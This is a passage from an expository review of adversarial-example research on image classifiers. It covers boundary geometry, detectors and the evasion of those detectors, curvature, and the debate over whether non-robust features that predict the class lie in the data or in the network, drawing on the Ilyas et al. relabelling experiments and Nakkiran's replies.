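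A single measurement step on CIFAR-10 is larger than the whole perturbation that OptMargin typically adds, so the measurements can't locate the nearest point on the boundary, which an attack finds by following the gradient. They describe the wider region around an image that random noise would reach.

OptBrittle examples lay close to the boundary in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the original one. In one case, an image of a deer, perturbed so that the network labelled it "horse", was surrounded by points labelled "deer". OptMargin examples lay farther from the boundary. On MNIST, their neighbours also included more classes other than the original, which made the correct label even less likely to win a vote among them. Clean images still tolerated more random noise than either kind of adversarial example.

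He et al. summarised each image by its minimum and median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, clean images and OptMargin examples overlapped too much for any threshold on either number to separate them well. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from clean images in random directions on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. Both results are possible because adversarial training targets the worst direction and needn't improve the typical one.

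They summarised the neighbouring classes with a measure called purity. The purity of the top $k$ classes is the largest share of directions that lead to any $k$ classes. If 700 of 1,000 directions led to "deer" and 200 to "horse", the top-one purity would be 0.7 and the top-two purity 0.9. Purity was especially high around OptBrittle examples, which explains why a vote corrects them so easily. It was much less useful for telling OptMargin and FGSM examples from clean images.

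### Detecting adversarial examples from their surroundings

The full set of measurements might separate the groups even though no single number did. He et al. trained two small neural networks to classify an input as clean or adversarial from its sorted boundary distances and first three purity scores. They trained one on OptBrittle examples and the other on OptMargin examples, then tested each on both attacks.

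| Detector trained on | Image classifier | OptMargin missed | OptBrittle missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptBrittle | MNIST, normal training | 74.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| OptBrittle | MNIST, adversarial training | 39.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| OptBrittle | CIFAR-10, normal training | 56.8% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| OptBrittle | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 51.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| OptMargin | MNIST, normal training | 7.2% | 0.6% | 9.6% |
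| OptMargin | MNIST, adversarial training | 14.5% | 0.4% | 10.3% |
| OptMargin | CIFAR-10, normal training | 5.3% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| OptMargin | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

For the normally trained MNIST network, the detector trained on OptMargin has a worst-case accuracy of 90.4%, meaning its accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. That group is the clean images, 9.6% of which it wrongly flags. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the worst-case accuracy is 96.4%, but that test used only about 100 examples.

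On the normally trained MNIST network, a detector trained only on OptBrittle examples missed 1% of OptBrittle examples but 74.1% of OptMargin examples, because it had learned features specific to OptBrittle. Training on OptMargin transferred much better to OptBrittle, presumably because a detector that can recognise the subtler OptMargin examples can also recognise the more obvious OptBrittle ones.

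FGSM examples were even harder to detect. Detectors trained on them missed 12.8% on MNIST and 32.9% on CIFAR-10. In a small ImageNet test, the detector missed 41% and wrongly flagged 39% of clean images, which is not far from guessing. FGSM takes a step of fixed size however close the boundary is, so its successful examples often land well inside the wrong region. A larger, cruder perturbation can therefore be harder to detect from the boundary than a minimised one.

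He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the surroundings of a clean image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues partly answered this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they designed new attacks specifically against thirteen published defences. One of these defences was a detector that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2019. It flags an input if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label.

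A typical clean image passes both checks because it is far from the boundary in most directions but close to it in a few. An OptBrittle example fails the noise check. An example deep inside the wrong region passes the noise check but fails the step check. Tramèr and colleagues say the step check would have stopped He's attack. But they found that many images have adversarial examples that pass both checks, and they used such examples to evade the detector.

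The detector was weak partly because its code left out the sign operation from its PGD attack, which made the number of steps a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues thought a standard version would probably have worked better. The thirteen did not include He's own detector. Still, the result makes it unlikely that adversarial examples must have unusual surroundings, though some do because of how the attack found them.

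Adversarial and natural images can still differ on average. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measured how much Gaussian noise an image can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. For large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples tolerated significantly less noise than natural images. But some adversarial examples may tolerate as much noise as natural images, and an attacker can search for them.

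### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The right class often surrounds an adversarial example, so the example could lie in a small isolated pocket of the wrong class. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) tested this on ImageNet by searching for paths between images with the same predicted label, through images that all keep that label. Their algorithm first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the class region, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest amount that restores the label and repeats the procedure on each half.

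The study found a path that stayed within one class for all 1,000 pairs in each of three groups. The first group paired two ordinary images, the second paired an ordinary image with an adversarial example, and the third paired an ordinary image with random noise that an attack had pushed into the class. The later version of the study, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, reports that the paths were on average about 0.01% longer than a straight line. The researchers checked closely spaced points rather than every point, so they could have missed a thin gap. But the evidence suggests that an image perturbed into the class "puma" lies in the same connected region as real pumas.

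These regions are connected but far from convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually left it.

To study the boundary's shape up close, Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature. Let $F$ be the difference between the logits of two classes, so that the boundary between them is the set where $F=0$. At a boundary point, the curvature in a direction $v$ along the surface is

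$$\kappa(v)=\frac{v^{\mathsf T}H\,v}{\|v\|_2^2\,\|\nabla F\|_2},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. A value of zero means that the boundary is flat in that direction. For two networks on CIFAR-10, the researchers calculated the curvature at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. It was close to zero in most directions and clearly nonzero in only a few.

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ from an image in $n$ dimensions, and an attacker can pick the best direction within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. The perturbation must then be about $r\sqrt{n/m}$ long to cross the boundary. This length falls from about $r\sqrt n$ for random noise ($m = 1$) to $r$ for the best perturbation ($m = n$), the same factor of about $\sqrt n$ as in the linear argument. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) proves bounds that cover this whole range for curved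 boundaries too, provided the curvature is limited.

The few curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most strongly curved directions around 100 training images and extracted those the images shared. The boundary was also unusually curved in these shared directions near images not used to find them. Fawzi and colleagues then measured how much of various changes to an image lay in the subspace spanned by the 200 leading directions.

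| Type of change | Share of its length in the 200 shared directions (LeNet) | Same, for NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Noise confined to the subspace also changed labels much more often than noise outside it. These results fit the earlier evidence from universal perturbations that images share their vulnerable directions. They don't show that curvature causes the vulnerability, since training could produce both.

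The curvature near clean images also tends to have one sign, which Bell and colleagues take as evidence that class regions are highly non-convex. Seen from a point just past the boundary, the same surface curves the opposite way. On CIFAR-10, the sign of the average curvature correctly identified at least 93% of clean images and at least 93% of minimally perturbed ones. On ImageNet, a related method detected perturbations to GoogLeNet with more than 95% accuracy and recovered the original label 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as large, a weakness it shares with He's detector.

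### How the training data shape the boundary

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argued that a network's boundary lies close to the data only in directions that help the network tell the classes apart. They investigated this by changing the training data, because measuring a trained network can't reveal why its boundary is closer in some directions than in others.

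They first trained a deep network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 in the separating direction, 12.4 when searching over all combinations of the 99 noise directions, and 102 when searching only within a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise.

Nobody knows in advance which directions are useful in photographs, so the researchers sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundaries were close to the inputs in low-frequency directions and much further away in high-frequency ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

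To test whether this pattern of distances came from the network design or the images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the pattern largely swapped too, so the data must have been responsible for much of it.

They then removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. When a network was trained on the filtered images, its decision boundary was far from the images along those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images was only about three percentage points lower. A network trained on the originals classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, because it had boundaries along the high frequencies and removing those frequencies moved many images across them. These boundaries also moved away when the researchers trained an ordinary network for a few more epochs (passes through the data)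 on filtered images. A network therefore keeps a nearby boundary along a direction only while that direction helps it classify its training data.

The boundary can also change abruptly when the data change slightly. In another artificial problem, a network could separate the classes using either a simple but weak feature or a strong feature that required a complicated alternating pattern. When the weak feature was smaller than 0.2, the network relied on the strong feature and was almost insensitive to the weak one. Once the weak feature exceeded 0.5, the network switched to it. Test accuracy was 100% both before and after the switch, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in the boundary.

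Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues think adversarial training exploits this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations added during training were mostly low-frequency, yet the boundary moved away from the images most in high-frequency directions. When they replaced only 100 training images with perturbed versions and continued training, the boundary moved much further from those images but changed far less around 1,000 others.

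These interventions are stronger evidence than the boundary measurements alone, because changing the data changed the boundary. They also fit the proposal that adversarial perturbations use non-robust features, which predict the label but are easy to alter. But they explain the relative distances to the boundary in different directions better than the absolute distances. That a direction helps separate the classes doesn't explain why the boundary lies within a few brightness steps of almost every photograph.

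In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. After every epoch, they estimated it for 1,000 images using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear version. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, including late in training when accuracy was barely changing. With adversarial training, the distance declined much less, and on MNIST it rose slightly.

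Mickisch and colleagues had no proven explanation for why the distance to the boundary shrank. They thought overfitting was unlikely because the distance shrank while test error was still falling, and it was about the same for training and test images. They also doubted that the networks were too small to keep the boundary further away, since the same designs did so under adversarial training. This argument is weaker, because adversarially trained networks usually lose some accuracy on clean images, and a small network might be unable to combine high clean accuracy with a distant boundary. Part of the decline may come from the loss function, which penalises mistakes and so moves the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. Those images then count as correct but lie very close to the boundary. However, Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary also moved closer to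 images in general, so this effect could not explain the whole decline.

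## Do perturbations contain real information about the classes?

An adversarial perturbation could exploit a quirk of one trained network, a direction in pixel space that sways the scores but has nothing to do with the classes. Or it could change something in the image that does predict the class, although people can't see it. The experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues support the second possibility, because their networks kept a nearby boundary only along directions that helped with classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, had already tested it more directly. If perturbations contain information about the classes, a network should be able to learn the classes from them alone.

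### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the pictured object looks. Their definitions are for two classes, labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

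A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho .$$

The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the formula requires them to agree on average over the data distribution $D$. If the two classes are equally common, the left-hand side is the correlation between feature and label, which can't exceed 1.

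A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the infimum is the lowest value an attacker can force. The attacker sees each image and its label and picks the worst perturbation for that image. The feature must still agree with the label on average under these perturbations.

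A useful non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]<0 .$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps classify clean images, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Whether a feature is robust depends on the maximum perturbation size allowed, since a feature that still points to the right class under perturbations of length 0.1 may point to the wrong one at 0.5. A feature that is useful on average can also mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features.

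A classifier in this framework adds up weighted features and takes the sign, $C(x)=\mathrm{sign}\big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\big)$. A deep network fits this description if we treat the activations of its last hidden layer as the features, because the final layer only weights and adds them. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label. The loss doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, so a dog's ears and an invisible pattern in its fur count equally if they predict "dog" equally well.

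### A toy case with 3,072 weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which features that are almost useless individually together make a classifier both accurate and fragile. In an example with 3,072 features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, each feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.072 times the label. The two classes overlap almost completely on any single feature, so its sign matches the label only 52.9% of the time.

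The average of all the features has the same mean, 0.072 times the label, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. The mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label for 99.997% of inputs.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.144, about a seventh of its standard deviation. The attacker moves every feature against the label, so that its mean becomes $0.072-0.144=-0.072$ times the label. The average is then right for 0.003% of inputs. If the attacker instead adds or subtracts 0.144 at random, the changes mostly cancel and the accuracy is still 99.996%. Under the definitions, the average, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.97 before the attack and $-0.97$ after it.

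The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here the classifier's equal weights are already the best possible for these features, so more training data would not improve them.

Tsipras and colleagues add one strong feature that equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability 95%. An attacker who can change it by only 0.144 can't flip its sign. They prove that any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta=19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. For a standard type of linear classifier, they also prove that adversarial training reaches this solution, while ordinary training ends up above 99% accuracy on clean inputs and below 1% under attack.

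Real digits behave similarly, at least for linear classifiers. On MNIST, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Filtering the training images

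If a network is fragile because of features in its training images, ordinary training should produce a robust network once those features no longer predict the label. Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the ones responsible, so Ilyas et al. used a robust network to filter them out.

They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of its last hidden layer. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its activations close to those of $x$:

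$$x_r=\arg\min_{z\in[0,1]^n}\|g(z)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

They gave the result $x_r$ the label $y$. Features the robust network doesn't use should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, which has no connection with $y$. This assumes that the descent doesn't change these features, which they couldn't guarantee.

They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. For comparison, they used the same procedure to build a second dataset from a normally trained network. The images in this second dataset mostly resemble the random images they started from, so their labels look wrong to a person. They also made a version of each dataset starting from random noise.

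| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset (from images) | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset (from noise) | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset (from images) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
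| Ordinary, non-robust dataset (from noise) | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset withstood about half of the attacks at length 0.25, while one trained on the original photographs withstood almost none. Stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the first network's accuracy under attack by no more than two points. This rules out any claim that the network design or the optimiser makes a classifier fragile whatever the data, because the same design and optimiser produced a partly robust network here.

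The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap is due to ordinary overfitting. For perturbations of length 0.25, the network had a robust accuracy of 77% on its training images and 62% on new images made in the same way. Its robust accuracy fell further, to 48%, on real photographs because they differ from these artificial images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a harsher test. At a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, a network trained on their robust dataset had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because the new budget allows much longer perturbations. But the filtered images gave the network only a small part of the robustness that adversarial training provides, and Crawford and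 colleagues conclude that the images still contain non-robust features.

Another objection is that the robustness came from the adversarially trained network, which shaped every image in the set. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. But they found the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture, so the images don't simply encode the first network's weights. The experiment shows that ordinary training on a suitable dataset can produce some robustness, but it doesn't offer a way to get robustness without adversarial training somewhere in the process.

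### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The result for the non-robust dataset was also surprising, because a network trained on it classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly even though the dataset's labels look wrong to a person. Ilyas et al. then ran a second group of experiments to find out whether a network could learn this much from small perturbations alone.

The toy case shows what should happen if perturbations alter useful features. If we shift every weak feature of an input by 0.144 against its label and then give the input the opposite label, each feature has a mean of 0.072 times the new label, as in clean data. A classifier trained on these apparently mislabelled inputs therefore learns the right weights. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes the alternative, in which the original classifier is fragile because it puts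 a large weight on a coordinate that predicts nothing. An attack then only needs to move that coordinate. A new classifier trained on the perturbed inputs learns to rely on the same useless coordinate and should do no better than chance on clean data.

For photographs, the procedure was as follows.

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a new label $t$.
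3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD to make the network assign the image to class $t$, keeping the perturbation within a Euclidean length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. Save the perturbed image with the label $t$.
5. Train a new network on the saved images and test it on unmodified test images with their correct labels.

They built two such datasets. In one, the new labels were random. In the other, each class took the label of the next class on the list, so CIFAR-10 dogs were labeled "frog" and frogs were labeled "horse". They repeated the experiment on restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal groups such as dogs, birds and insects, with perturbations of length up to 3.

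| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels moved by the fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, because 118 of the dataset's 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs. But the relabelled data don't train a classifier to do this, because the random labels are spread evenly over the groups and the fixed rule gives all the dogs a different label.

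The fixed rule is the harder test because some robust information can leak into the dataset with random labels. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, which the attack moves to 1.1, and half dogs, which it moves to $-0.9$. Their average is $+0.1$, and the images labelled "dog" average $-0.1$. A network could learn from this small difference that high values mean "cat", and then classify clean images perfectly without using any non-robust feature.

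Under the fixed rule, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a robust feature value of 0.9, and every dog is labelled "cat" and has a value of $-0.9$. The robust feature now predicts the new label very well, but a network that relied on it would get every clean image wrong. Any success on clean images must come from features that the perturbation flipped, despite a visible signal that points the other way.

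Ilyas et al. also scored the CIFAR-10 network against test labels moved by the same rule, to measure how much it had used each signal. The network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the images and the moved label for 16.2%. It had therefore learned more from the nearly invisible perturbation than from the visible animal, although both predicted its training labels. On the remaining 40% or so of the images, it followed neither signal, so the conflict between them harmed its learning.

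They also ran the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. A small perturbation can't flip robust features, so these images should contain little information about the new class. With random labels, the new network's accuracy on clean images dropped from 63.3% to 25.2%. With the fixed rule, it dropped from 43.7% to 5.8%, and the network gave 65.5% of the images the label that the rule assigns to their true class. For example, it learned to label dogs as frogs, as a person would have from the same pictures.

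The accuracies are measured at the end of training, because a validation set made the same way would also have wrong labels and couldn't show when to stop. A newer set of test images, CIFAR-10.1, helps address the concern that researchers had tuned their methods too closely to the CIFAR-10 test set. The network trained with random labels got 55% right on CIFAR-10.1, and the one trained under the fixed rule got 44%.

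Crawford and colleagues also repeated both relabelling experiments and again got accuracy far above chance. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the random-label version on five sets of small medical images, with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally. On tissue slides, training on the relabelled images gave 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for ordinary training. On chest X-rays, a two-class task, it gave 81.62%. They assigned labels at random rather than by a fixed rule, so leakage could account for some of this accuracy.

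Non-robust features helped on images like those in the training set, but mostly stopped helping when the images changed. Adversarial training, which discourages these features, reduced accuracy on the tissue slides to 76.08%. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network averaged 45.78% and the ordinary one only 24.89%. These results bear on whether a hospital would want a network to use non-robust features, but the changes were artificial, the images were 32 by 32 pixels, and pictures from a different hospital might give another result.

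### Two ways of measuring distance

In a simple mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the data. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. One has mean $\mu$ and the other $-\mu$, and both have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and predicts

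$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\big(x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

Because of the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, the classifier measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), whereas the attacker's limit is on Euclidean length. A step of length 0.5 counts the same against this limit in every direction, but it is half a standard deviation in a direction where the points have a standard deviation of 1, and five standard deviations where they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

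In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal coordinate measures some property of shape and the vertical coordinate some property of texture. The two classes are centred at $(1.5,\ 0.25)$ and $(-1.5,\ -0.25)$. Each has a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, so the classes form two flat ellipses, one a little higher than the other. Shape alone would classify 93.3% of points correctly, and texture alone 99.4%.

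The fitted classifier gives shape a weight of $1.5/1^2=1.5$ and texture a weight of $0.25/0.1^2=25$. Its decision boundary, $1.5x_1+25x_2=0$, is an almost horizontal line between the ellipses. It classifies 99.8% of points correctly but passes only 0.34 from each centre, although the centres are about 3 apart. An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.5 can push it almost straight down and change its texture from 0.25 to $-0.25$, the average texture of the other class. Accuracy drops to 8.4%. Texture is both the more useful feature in this drawing and the non-robust one.

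The boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here it tilts because a direction along which the data vary little separates the classes, not because the model overfits. A larger sample would not remove the tilt.

The first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues puts a number on the mismatch. The attacker tries to raise the loss, which in this model measures how unlikely the input is for its own class, and pays a penalty of $C$ times the squared length of the perturbation. (The theorem as printed has the plain length, but the proof uses the square.) If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance in direction $i$, the average loss rises, up to a constant factor, by

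$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

This holds when $C$ is larger than one divided by the smallest variance. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the data's geometry then matches the attacker's. With $C=200$ and the drawing's variances of 1 and 0.01, the sum is about 3.01, nearly all of it from texture. Spreading the same total variance evenly over both directions would reduce the sum to about 0.04.

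The class means don't appear in this formula. It measures how unusual a perturbation can make an input look for its class, not how often the predicted label changes. If the texture averaged zero in both classes, the classifier would give it no weight, but the vulnerability given by the theorem would be the same. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of a mismatch better than it supports the specific claim about useful features.

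The second theorem describes what robust training changes. The learner still finds the true mean, but its estimate of the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the budget grows. This is the covariance of the perturbed points. The attack stretches the clouds, mostly in the narrow directions, and the learner fits the stretched clouds. In the drawing, a budget of about 0.5 corresponds to $\lambda=4$.

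| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned standard deviation of shape | 1 | 1.21 |
| Learned standard deviation of texture | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Weight on shape | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| Weight on texture | 25 | 0.82 |
| Distance from each centre to the boundary | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| Accuracy on clean points | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 | 8.4% | 85.5% |

Robust training changes the boundary from nearly horizontal to steep. The classifier still uses texture but gives it far less weight than the clean data would justify, which lowers its clean accuracy by about four points. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two centres falls from 77 degrees with ordinary training to 29 degrees with robust training. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this in their third theorem, for the worst possible position of the means. This closer alignment may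 explain why the input gradients of robust networks look more like recognisable objects, as Tsipras and colleagues had observed.

These numbers only illustrate the theorem, which holds for perturbation budgets below some unspecified threshold. The theorem limits the average squared length of the perturbations, and this is nearly the same as limiting each perturbation only in high dimensions. Robustness also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas et al. also give an arrangement of two classes for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

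Results on Gaussian data can also be misleading about photographs. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), adversarial training on such data can reach perfect clean accuracy even when the attacker is arbitrarily strong and its perturbations put almost every training point on the wrong side of the boundary. This does not happen on CIFAR-10. The evidence that photographs contain useful non-robust features therefore has to come from the relabelling experiments.

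### What the experiments leave open

Ilyas et al. mainly claim that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well. A footnote allows that there may be other causes, and the same six researchers (Engstrom et al.) later spelled out two things they had not meant to claim.

Adversarial examples can also be bugs. Overfitting to a small sample can produce them, as can high-dimensional geometry, and Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that don't transfer between models and contain nothing a new network can learn about the classes. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) doesn't deny this, but argues that fixing such bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples. As long as useful non-robust features exist and training doesn't discourage their use, networks will learn them and attackers will be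 able to change them to indicate a different class.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" was not meant as a claim that the dataset is the only cause of adversarial perturbations. Images may contain a useful non-robust feature that not every network learns, and perhaps only some architectures can learn it. In the paper's comparison of five architectures, those that learned more from the fixed-rule dataset were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

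Ilyas and colleagues regard some older explanations as compatible with theirs. Robust training may need more examples because it discards non-robust features, and so uses less of the information in each image. Models may be sensitive to random noise because they rely on these same features, which noise should disturb more than it does robust ones. They also suggest that universal perturbations consist of non-robust features. They offer these as interpretations, and the relabelling experiments don't test them.

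The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. It includes the sum of a useful robust feature, such as the outline of a dog, and a fragile signal that predicts nothing. The sum correlates with the label, and an attacker can flip it through the fragile signal, so it meets the definition even though only its robust part is useful. Such sums can't explain the result of the fixed-rule experiment. The perturbation would flip only the useless signal and the outline would still belong to the original class, so a network trained on the new labels would fail on clean images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, that some fragile signals are themselves predictive.

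It is less clear what the features are. The experiments detect them only through what a second network learns, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way ordinary image features are. The accuracies also don't measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from such features. An accuracy of 43.7% shows that the perturbations contain a good deal of information about the classes, but much of their effect on the original network could still come from that network's own quirks.

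## Are non-robust features in the data or in the network?

The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues show that a network can learn to classify photographs from small perturbations, even when the training images have wrong labels. They explain this by proposing that the perturbations contain features of the classes. But another network computed the perturbations, so they might instead contain information about that network. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that none of the commenters' replication attempts failed. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh, who had both been sceptical, each reimplemented the relabelling experiments and found the same effect, so the disagreement is about what the results mean.

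### Perturbations that fool only one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to make perturbations with no class information in them. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient towards the wrong class, and this gradient may contain real information about that class. For example, an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" might make the image bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks would also respond to the blue, so Nakkiran used them to remove it.

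Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack lowers

$$J(x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}J_i(x',y),$$

where $J$ is the attacked network's loss on the wrong label $t$, and $J_i$ is the loss of the $i$-th other network on the correct label $y$. The attack thus looks for a change that fools one network while the other ten still give the right answer. Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18, then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, in which every image gets the label of the next class and a perturbation towards it.

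| Budget and attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Network trained on the perturbed images: correct labels | Same network: moved labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm 8/255, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Maximum norm 8/255, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Euclidean 2.5, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Euclidean 2.5, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

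Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but almost never fooled the new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels, as a person would from the same pictures, so it misclassified nearly every clean image.

These figures don't prove that the perturbations are free of class information. The second term of the loss falls whenever the other ten networks become more confident in the original class, so the attack may have strengthened that class's non-robust features. The visible object and the non-robust features would then both point to the original class, and a new network could fit the moved labels without learning anything else. Either way, whatever fooled the attacked network had almost no effect on the new one.

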